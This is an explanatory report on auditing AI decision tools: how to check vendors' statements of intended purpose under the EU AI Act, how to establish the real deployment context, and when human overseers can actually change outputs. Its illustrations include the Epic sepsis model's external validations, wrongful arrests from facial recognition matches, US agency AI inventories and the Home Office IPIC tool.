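| Known limits | In testing, the top half of the list held 352 of the 400 applicants whom recruiters wanted to interview (88%), but only 57 of the 80 among them whose CVs were under a page (71%) | A test report with other figures, or a much lower result on the buyer's own applicants |

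A reviewer could disprove the vendor's sentence about inputs in an afternoon. She submits each of fifty old applications twice without changes, because some models give slightly different scores to the same text, and then a third time with only the name changed. If the scores for each unchanged pair are within two points of each other, but changing the name moves eleven of the scores by ten points or more, the sentence is false. Punzi and colleagues include a related method, the ablation test, in the evidence that developers could offer. Developers remove an attribute from the CV and see how the score changes. A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the tool could ignore the date of birth, as the vendor claims, and still mark down older applicants based on the year they left school, which reveals their age.

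Testing the sentence on limits takes longer. The company's own recruiters review a past year's applications without seeing any scores and pick 100 people they would interview. The reviewer then has the tool rank the whole pool. If the vendor's 88% holds for this company, about 88 of the 100 should appear in the top half, and there is less than a 1% chance that fewer than 80 would. A result of 70 would mean the tool works worse on these applicants or this company's recruiters want different people from the vendor's. In either case, the company can't rely on the vendor's figure.

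The sentence about reading each application is different because it puts a condition on the buyer. If the buyer's recruiters skip the reading, the buyer has departed from the intended purpose, though the vendor has not lied. The reviewer needs records of actual use to discover the departure.

Legally, the intended purpose covers only some of the eight elements. Spain's AI supervisory agency divides it into the use the provider designed the system for, the context of use, and the terms and conditions of use, according to Mondaq's summary of the agency's guide to technical documentation. The documents that the Act requires cover inputs and accuracy under other headings. Reviewers still benefit from seeing all eight elements on one page, because a figure such as 88% is meaningful only alongside the jobs and languages it was measured on.

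### What the provider must write down, and who gets to read it

The Act requires two main documents, for different readers. One is the technical documentation, which is meant to show national authorities and notified bodies that the system complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must complete it before selling the system or putting it into service, and must keep it up to date. Smaller companies may supply the same elements in a simplified form, which the Commission must design. Since the 2026 amendment, this option has also covered firms that have just outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Under the Spanish guide, a provider should have a procedure for updating this documentation when the system changes, and should keep it for ten years.

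The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, and the system's intended purpose comes first, together with the provider's name and the version. Further on, the provider must explain:

- what it designed the system to optimise for, and on what assumptions about the people it will be used on;
- how it tested the system, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
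- how accurate the system is overall in relation to its intended purpose, and how accurate it is for particular groups;
- why its performance metrics suit this system;
- which human oversight measures the system needs.

In the explanation of metrics, the hiring assistant's vendor would have to justify counting how many interview-worthy applicants reach the top half. A buyer who reads only the top twenty names would have good reason to object to that measure.

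The instructions for use, which go to the deployer, must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, so a false statement in them is a breach. They must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and what could reduce it, the risks from foreseeable misuse, and the oversight measures. The provider has to state the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and a buyer should ask why if that entry is missing. Article 13 does not list excluded uses separately, but the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says the instructions should educate deployers about both intended and precluded uses.

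A compliance officer at the buying company can therefore expect the instructions but has no general right to the technical documentation. If she wants the signed test reports, she has to negotiate for them in the contract. The duties start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, so she has until then to do this.

Sometimes the vendor lacks the information. Punzi and colleagues look at recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. The model's supplier must give detailed documentation to the AI Office and national authorities, but only a higher-level version to the vendor. The vendor must still show that the hiring tool complies, even if it can't find out how the model was trained or why its developers made particular choices. Article 25 requires the two companies to set out the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement, and the compliance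 officer can ask whether that agreement exists.

Developers of recruitment tools have a lot to document even when they have full access. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's compliance and development teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question asks which features of a candidate the developers assume will predict job performance. They have not yet evaluated the toolkit empirically, so it is better evidence of how much the Act requires than of whether answering the questions produces a better system.

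### Formats for recording purpose

Researchers designed standard forms for describing AI before the Act existed. The best known is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short account of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and later formats and finds that none covers everything in the Act's documentation rules across a system's whole life. It offers three templates, for data, models and applications.

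| Format | Subject | What it records about purpose | What a reviewer of the hiring tool would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2019) | A trained model | Intended use, performance and limits of the model | The decision that recruiters make with it |
| Use Case Cards (2024) | One use of a system | The intended purpose and the people concerned | Test results for that purpose |
| AI Cards (2024) | A system in outline | The use, as background to technical features and risk management | Detail about the parts and how the developers tested them |
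| TechOps (2025) | Data, model and application, separately | Purpose, target users, deployment context and prohibited uses | Independent confirmation |

For the hiring assistant, a model card is the least useful of these, although it is probably the one a vendor will already have. If the vendor built its tool on a general language model, the people who wrote the card did not have warehouse jobs in mind. Use Case Cards come closest to the statement in the worked example. The TechOps application template includes fields for most of the same elements and links them to the model and data documentation.

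The TechOps model template also has a section called "Known Usages", where developers who build on a model can add what they use it for. A reviewer could compare that list with the intended uses. But developers don't have to add anything, so a short list may only mean that few reported their uses. Lucaj and colleagues also recommend preserving each version of the documentation unchanged, which would let a reviewer see whether a vendor widened the stated purpose after the tests.

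One example of a useful statement of limits is in the documentation for a model that outlines people in photographs. A clothing retailer uses the model to recommend sizes. The documentation reports similar performance across genders and skin tones but a small, detectable difference between body shapes. Because errors can grow as they pass through the rest of a system, this gives the people building the size recommender a reason to test the complete system on different body shapes.

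These forms help a reviewer only if people fill them in well. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A reviewer most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, because they show where the intended use should stop. Developers write these cards voluntarily, so the pattern may not hold for a file that the law requires. That file will be harder to study, because providers prepare it for authorities and need not publish it.

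Interviews by Lucaj and colleagues suggest why people leave gaps. Seven of their fifteen participants worried that templates covering the whole life of a system would overwhelm someone working on one part of it, and eight worried about entering the same information several times. Lucaj and colleagues report that developers would mainly record what their tools can generate automatically while they write code. Tools can generate version numbers and test scores, but no tool can work out from the code that a vendor means its product for warehouse jobs, so somebody has to write the purpose by hand. The participants were mostly researchers, developers and managers, and none had the job title of auditor, so the interviews are better evidence of how the templates suit the people who complete them than of how far a reviewer could rely on the result. Even a completed entry may be false or fabricated.

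### The older practice for medical devices

Makers of medical devices have long had to prove that their devices do what their stated purpose claims. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, and both definitions cover claims made in promotional material. The regulation requires manufacturers to support that purpose with clinical evidence. In the United States, a company can often bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but only if the two have the same intended use.

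In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The authorisation specified the patients (adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease), the finding (more than mild disease) and the camera. The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It advised against using the software on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy. A clinic that wanted to screen fifteen-year-olds could not rely on the study, because nobody had tested the software on them for screening.

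Likewise, by writing "warehouse and shop jobs in Ireland or Germany", the hiring assistant's vendor has committed itself to testing the tool on applicants for those jobs, and it needs new tests if it later adds office jobs. But a hiring tool's results are harder to verify. Specialists can check whether the eye software was right by examining the patient thoroughly, whereas nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The vendor can mostly measure agreement with recruiters, who may be wrong or biased themselves. The FDA also examined the evidence for IDx-DR before anyone could buy it, while the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own.

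### Can a provider write its way out of its duties?

The provider writes the statement and much of the law depends on it, so a vendor might call its product "a formatting aid for CVs" to try to avoid the high-risk rules. The 2026 amendment gave providers more say in how the product safety rules apply, because the European Union's preamble now makes a "safety function" depend on the purpose the provider determines.

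But a provider can't state a narrow purpose and sell to a wide market for long. Companies that want help choosing candidates won't buy a tool sold only as a formatting aid, so the provider has to tell them that the tool helps choose candidates. That claim then becomes part of the intended purpose. A reviewer who finds it in a brochure doesn't need to prove what the provider privately intended.

Some rules also apply whatever purpose the provider states. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the Commission's example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The provider may describe its purpose as efficiency, but the software counts as a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. The 2026 amendment keeps this test of what a failure could cause. It also bans AI that generates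 intimate images of people without their consent. From December 2026, the ban will cover systems, whatever their stated purpose, for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them.

These rules don't help much with hiring tools, because Annex III depends on intended purpose. The objection still holds for a vendor that makes modest claims in writing and bigger ones on sales calls. A reviewer can make that harder by collecting the website, brochure, contract and instructions on the same day, keeping dated copies in case the vendor edits them, and recording the demonstration with the vendor's permission. She can then ask the vendor to confirm in writing that its list of intended uses is complete. If two of these sources contradict each other, she can raise the specific contradiction with the vendor or an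 authority. If they all agree but customers use the tool for something else, the vendor's statement stands and the customers may have become providers themselves.

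## How can a reviewer find out how the system is really used?

A reviewer needs to know the deployment context, meaning which version of the system the deployer runs, who uses it, on whom, and what happens after an output. She can't learn this from the vendor's statement of purpose. The deployer holds most of these facts, but they are often scattered across departments, and some may not be written down. She needs them even to decide how closely to examine the system. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, notes that it is difficult to designate what counts as high risk outside a specific context of use.

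### Nine facts about a deployment

The examples here come from the city department that wants to rank housing benefit applications, and the figures are invented.

| Fact | How it can change the risk |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | The vendor tested version 3, but the department runs version 2 and has switched on an option that hides low-ranked files |
| Decision threshold | With the cut-off at 40 points the tool marks 300 applications a month for refusal; at 50 it marks 700 |
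| People affected | The tool may misjudge applicants without a fixed address if the vendor had few of them in its tests |
| Caseload | A caseworker with 60 files a day has less time to question a score than one with 15 |
| Users and their training | A temporary worker may read a low score as a weak claim when it only means that a document is missing |
| Data sources | Wage records that arrive three months late make someone who has just lost her job look well paid |
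| Action after an output | A low rank may delay a file by a week, or close it |
| Deadlines | If the month's budget closes on the 25th, families at the back of the queue may get nothing |
| Route of appeal | Applicants can't correct a wrong wage record if the refusal letter doesn't mention it |

Some of these facts are enough to show that staff can't be following a written procedure. Suppose the department receives 3,000 applications a month and has five caseworkers, each with 120 hours for reading files. That is 600 hours, or 12 minutes per application. If a proper reading takes 25 minutes, they can read at most 1,440 applications, or 48%. The reviewer therefore knows, before opening a log, that caseworkers can't be following a rule to read every file properly. If staff also use the score to choose which files to skip, the threshold matters far more than it would in a department with twice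 the staff.

### The sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Hospitals learned how much the deployment context matters from a tool that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells health records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic built the sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

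*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compares the model's scores with patients' outcomes at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model recalculated its scores every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

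At a score of 6 or higher, the model would have sent an alert for 6,971 stays, or 18% of them. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 patients who did. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Of the patients with sepsis that the model missed, 60% still got timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation (2021).

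The two AUC figures differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team measured sepsis differently. Epic defined sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal one and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it measured something of little use to a nurse, who needs to be alerted to patients nobody has noticed yet.

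Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals must do first. The threshold doesn't explain much, because the AUC covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have produced fewer alerts but missed even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed. The point about tuning is stronger, but it leaves open how many hospitals had done it.

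One academic health system is also a narrow base, because later studies of the same model showed that results depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments, a threshold of 6 caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

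Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made that adjustment. The second version did better than the first at every site, and its AUC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Results still differed a great deal between sites.

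| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the patient had no blood count in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing in the software would have looked wrong. The last row depends on how fast a hospital's laboratory works, because Epic advises against using first-hour scores for patients without a blood count. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that alerts may have affected their measurements. Under their definition, a patient has sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Sepsis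 rates stayed level after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small, but the definition still excludes untreated patients.

By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital that tells a reviewer it "uses the Epic Sepsis Model" could mean either version.

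### From the inventory to the people affected

A reviewer can start with the deployer's own inventory of AI systems, which US federal agencies have to publish. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists what agencies must enter for each use, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and the data behind it. The list has no field for the version, the threshold, the number of people affected or what staff do with an output, so an inventory is mainly useful for finding out that a tool exists. To find tools missing from the inventory, the reviewer can compare it with software licences, invoices and sign-in records.

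She then traces one real case from the first input to the last consequence. She should choose the case herself, preferably from complaints or refusals, because a department will tend to offer one that went well.

1. Get what the applicant submitted and what the system received, and compare them.
2. Establish which version, settings and threshold were in force on that day.
3. Retrieve the output and reconstruct the screen that the caseworker saw.
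4. Find out who acted next, when, and what else they looked at.
5. Follow the case to the letter, the payment or refusal, and any appeal.

Suppose the applicant sent in a payslip and a letter about the end of her job. The form software read the payslip but dropped the letter, so the tool scored her as employed. A caseworker had the file open for 40 seconds, and the stated reason for refusal was her income. From this one case, the reviewer learns that the data had a fault, that a low score can lead to refusal, and that the caseworker did little to check the score, but not how common any of this is. If the department can't say which version of the tool produced the score, the reviewer should record that as a finding too.

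Next the reviewer compares the written procedure with the logs. If caseworkers must read every file, she can count the files they closed within a minute and the refusals for files they never opened. A short opening time is better evidence than a long one, because a caseworker can leave a file open for forty minutes without reading it.

Logs leave out whatever happens outside the software, so she also watches people work. She might find a note on a monitor that reads "under 40, refuse", a spreadsheet that staff keep because they distrust the ranking, or a caseworker pasting an application into a chatbot. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends that audits cover how a system changes its operators' behaviour as well as the system itself. People are more careful when watched, so observation is better for discovering what staff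 do than for measuring how often they do it. If the department uses the ranking to decide something else, such as whom to investigate for fraud, it may have taken on the provider's duties.

A random sample lets her estimate how often a problem occurs. If the dropped attachment affects 5% of applications, a random sample of 60 will include at least one affected application about 95% of the time. She should draw the sample from the whole period and deliberately add some applications that were refused, that scored just below the threshold, or that nobody opened.

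Last, she interviews the people affected, who know what the letter told them and whether they could correct a mistake. Some won't have known that software was involved. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* summarises a Washington Post finding that police did not tell the people they arrested about the facial recognition search. Applicants who gave up won't be in the appeals file, so she might look for them through an advice centre.

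### Facial recognition leads that police treated as proof

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. He suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reconstructs the investigation. Months later a detective, Matthew Shute, submitted a still from a blurry video to a program that searches more than 250,000 police mug shots. The program's manual calls for a high-quality image, but a hood and a surgical mask hid part of the attacker's face. The program returned several people, and Shute pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old with no apparent connection to the scene.

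The city's policy describes such results as "nonscientific" and forbids officers to use them as the sole basis for a decision. In August 2021 officers showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure. A second detective told him to picture the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and the detective had him sign the photograph. The complaint stated only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Months after the arrest, an officer revealed under questioning that a body camera had recorded the session. In February 2024 a judge watched the recording and barred the identification, and prosecutors then dropped the charges.

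The witness's choice of Gatlin was weak support for the match, even without the detective's hints, because the software had selected Gatlin for his resemblance to the man in the video. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that a match may look so like the culprit that many people could not tell them apart. Yet the file would have seemed to comply with the policy, since it contained both a match and a witness to corroborate it. To see the problem, a reviewer has to follow the case in order and ask whether each piece of evidence would exist without the software. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the city agreed in a settlement that officers must collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant, a rule that is easier to check than "not the sole basis".

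The Post identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of these weren't detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Among the other 23, the Post found 15 departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, mostly against their own rules. It counted departments that did this at least once, so its figures don't show what share of arrests were made this way. Departments with detailed records may also not be typical.

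It also found eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. According to Fortune (2025), police had failed to check alibis in six of the cases and to collect key evidence in five. In one of the eight, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque. Checking the time stamp on the transaction would have caught this error, which no accuracy test of the software could have done.

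The wrongful arrests have continued, and ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, now counts more than a dozen, including two from July and August 2025. The Daily Record (2026), reporting on a woman jailed after a faulty match, quotes an Innocence Project lawyer who says that officers who leave facial recognition out of a warrant application are hiding the unreliable step. A judge who doesn't know facial recognition was used has no reason to ask about it.

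### Who must keep these facts in the EU

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, splits the work of recording how a high-risk system is used between its provider and its deployer.

| Article | Who | Duty | What a reviewer could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life | How long an overseer looked at each output |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Records for a case that someone disputes after a year |
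| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents | Anything staff do outside the system |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Evidence of what happened afterwards |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | Problems that deployers never report |

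Article 26 covers several more of the nine facts. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as searching a video for a face. Article 12 requires the logs to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 26, police must document each search of recorded material in the case file, and may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output. A log of this kind would have shown the weak image behind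 Gatlin's arrest. But because of the word "solely", police could still act on a match backed by weak evidence, as they could under the St. Louis policy.

The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 is the closest thing in the Act to a written description of the deployment context. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, the oversight measures, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the result and update the assessment when the facts change. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. The housing department would have to write an assessment, but a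 supermarket chain with a hiring tool normally would not.

Until these duties take effect in December 2027, the compliance officer can write them into the contract, preferably with a longer minimum than six months for keeping logs. If applicants have a year to appeal, the department should keep the logs for more than a year.

### US inventories and the high-impact rules

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires US federal agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, housing, job or safety. A use can be high-impact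 even if a human oversees the decision.

For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews;
- monitor it afterwards, including for changes in the context of use;
- train the operators and provide human oversight;
- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

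An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

Under the EU Act, a system's high-risk status depends mainly on its provider's intended purpose, whereas an American agency must consider how much weight the output carries in its own decisions. The American test makes evidence of actual use more important, and it also lets an agency lighten its duties by judging that its staff do not rely heavily on the tool. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether that holds for a particular agency depends on how often its recruiters depart from the software's suggestions, which the agency could measure.

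Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Not all of the increase reflects new uses of AI. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, such as including research projects it had previously left out.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline for the high-impact duties. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact. NASA stated that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed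 that nobody had completed the independent review. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

Relabelling can be correct, because a tool that searches old documents may not be the basis of any decision. A reviewer can check a new label by asking for the reasoning behind it. Where OMB presumes a category of use to be high-impact, an official must justify an exception in writing and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general concluded in September 2026 that the agency needed to classify its uses better.

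### Obstacles to finding out

Vendors often refuse access by citing trade secrets, and the auditors Groves interviewed about a New York hiring law routinely named access to data as their greatest obstacle. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the deployment context, because a threshold, a caseload or a refusal letter doesn't reveal how a model works. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's proprietary model using its scores and the hospital's patient records, although they could not see inside the model and criticised its opacity. OMB tells agencies without access to code or data to query the system and observe its outputs, or to send test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor knows it is being tested.

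Logs contain private details such as people's illnesses, debts and faces, so a reviewer who copies ten thousand case files creates a new privacy risk. She can usually work on the deployer's premises with a sample from which staff have removed the names, and take away only counts. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study each analysed their own patients and pooled the results without exchanging patient data. Deleting logs early also protects privacy, but it destroys the evidence an applicant needs for an appeal. A department can instead delete logs on schedule and keep the records of disputed cases.

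The same logs record how employees work. If managers use file-opening times to rank caseworkers, the caseworkers will learn to leave files open, and the times will no longer be useful evidence. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The reviewer can go further by reporting times for teams and by agreeing beforehand that the department won't use her data for discipline. The agreement should exclude deliberate misconduct from the start, so that the department doesn't have to break its promise if she finds a caseworker who refuses people without reading anything.

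General chatbots are the hardest part of the context to find, since a caseworker can use one without leaving anything in the case file. If she asks it to summarise a 30-page application and the summary omits the eviction notice, the log will show only that she opened the file and refused the application. OMB allows agencies to report twenty common uses in bulk, including summarising long reports, transcribing interviews and drafting documents. Agencies must still list a high-impact use separately, but someone has to recognise it as high-impact first. The records won't always survive either, because agencies don't have to preserve everything their use of AI produces, according to National Archives guidance described in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026).

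A ban on AI tools tends to push their use onto private phones. The department will probably learn more from an anonymous survey that asks staff which tools they used last week and for which tasks. It can then provide an approved chatbot that keeps a log, and add a line to each case file for any AI tool the caseworker used. Staff will sometimes leave that line blank, so a reviewer should treat a blank as missing information.

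## When does the person checking the output have real power to change it?

A log can show that a caseworker opened a file and approved a refusal without showing whether she could have done anything else. Suppose two caseworkers, Dana and Marek, use the housing department's ranking tool. Dana's screen shows the applicant's score, the words "recommended: refuse" and one button, "confirm". If she doesn't click it within fifteen seconds, the case goes to the back of her queue and returns an hour later. Marek can open the application and the payslips, phone the applicant, and enter a different decision. No letter goes out until he has decided, and the payments office acts on his decision. The log records both reviews as "reviewed by caseworker", with a name and a time.

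### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what an overseer would need to achieve it. She is effective only if she meets all four of their conditions:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
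- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Dana lacks causal power, so her knowledge and motives make no difference to the applicant. Marek has causal power but could fail on another condition. He would lack self-control if he were too short of sleep to follow what he was reading, or if the work were too dull for anyone to concentrate on. Sterz and colleagues' example of bad intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has plenty of power to change the output, and applicants would be better off if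 he had less.

Sterz and colleagues also describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a form for objections that nobody reads. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. How much power is enough depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need the ability to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

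### Seven conditions that leave evidence

A reviewer can't look up "epistemic access" in a department's files. She can look for seven more practical conditions.

| Condition | Evidence that an overseer has it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Decisions he changed, traced through to the payment | Supervisors routinely restore the software's result |
| Competence | He can explain how a particular score might be wrong | His training covered only which buttons to press |
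| Time | Minutes per case that match the length of the files | A quota that leaves a few seconds for each |
| Information beyond the output | His screen includes what the applicant sent in | He sees only the score and the software's reasons for it |
| A workable alternative | Rejected cases reach a decision about as fast as the others | Rejected cases wait for months in another queue |
| Timing | No letter or payment change precedes his decision | Payments stop overnight and he reviews the case next week |
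| No penalty for disagreeing | Accepting and rejecting take similar effort | Overrides lower his performance rating |

A job description that gives Marek authority is weaker evidence than one refusal he turned into a payment, because a colleague later in the process may reverse his decisions. The ordinary log helps little with the cases he left unchanged, since it records what he did but not which options he had. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on the European Commission's online forum, points out that the question is whether the person could have intervened in that particular situation, and that the answer depends on how the system is built as well as on what it logs. The reviewer can ask for the user permissions and screen settings that were in force on the day of each decision.

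Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because a competent person is roughly one who knows what to do and can do it, which their other conditions already cover. A reviewer should probably still check for competence, since the law requires it and training leaves records. Courses that show people the system's mistakes can help them recognise those mistakes later. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on the psychology of work to suggest that overseers who find their job satisfying and feel that their contribution matters are more likely to have the right intentions. That is plausible, but motivation would not give Dana any control beyond her one button.

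It is easy to assume that an overseer already has the information they need. If Marek sees a score of 31 and a note that the score reflects "stable income", he can judge whether the two fit together. But unless he can open what the applicant sent, he can't discover that the form software dropped her letter about her job ending. Sterz and colleagues observe that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do covers the output but doesn't mention the input.

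The order in which the overseer sees things also matters, because a number seen first tends to pull later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues mention two remedies. The software can withhold its output until the overseer has made up his own mind, or it can make him think about the case for a while before he decides, although people like a system less when it does this. Using one tool for many years may have an effect similar to anchoring. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of an intensive care doctor whose idea of which patients are in danger has come to resemble the warning system's criteria. When she overrides an alert, she is still partly relying on those criteria, so she is less independent of the system than she appears.

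An alternative has to be workable for the applicant as well as the overseer. If Marek can reject a refusal only by sending the family to a manual team with a nine-week backlog, he may reasonably decide that a quick refusal and an appeal would serve them better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of feasibility, which includes the effort, cost and risk of intervening.

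Whether a review comes in time depends much more on whether it happens before the output takes effect than on how many hours have passed. Baum and Laux compare reviews before and after that point. If the department holds a week's refusals until someone has read them, the reader can change every one. If it stops payments at midnight and Marek looks at the cases at nine the next morning, he is too late for a family whose rent was due.

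### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about people facing removal from the country. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals and other documents about the tool, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained under freedom of information law. According to the newspaper, officials could accept a recommendation by clicking one button and confirming that other records were up to date. To reject one, they had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. The Home Office said the tool follows fixed rules to help staff prioritise their work, and that an official reviews every recommendation.

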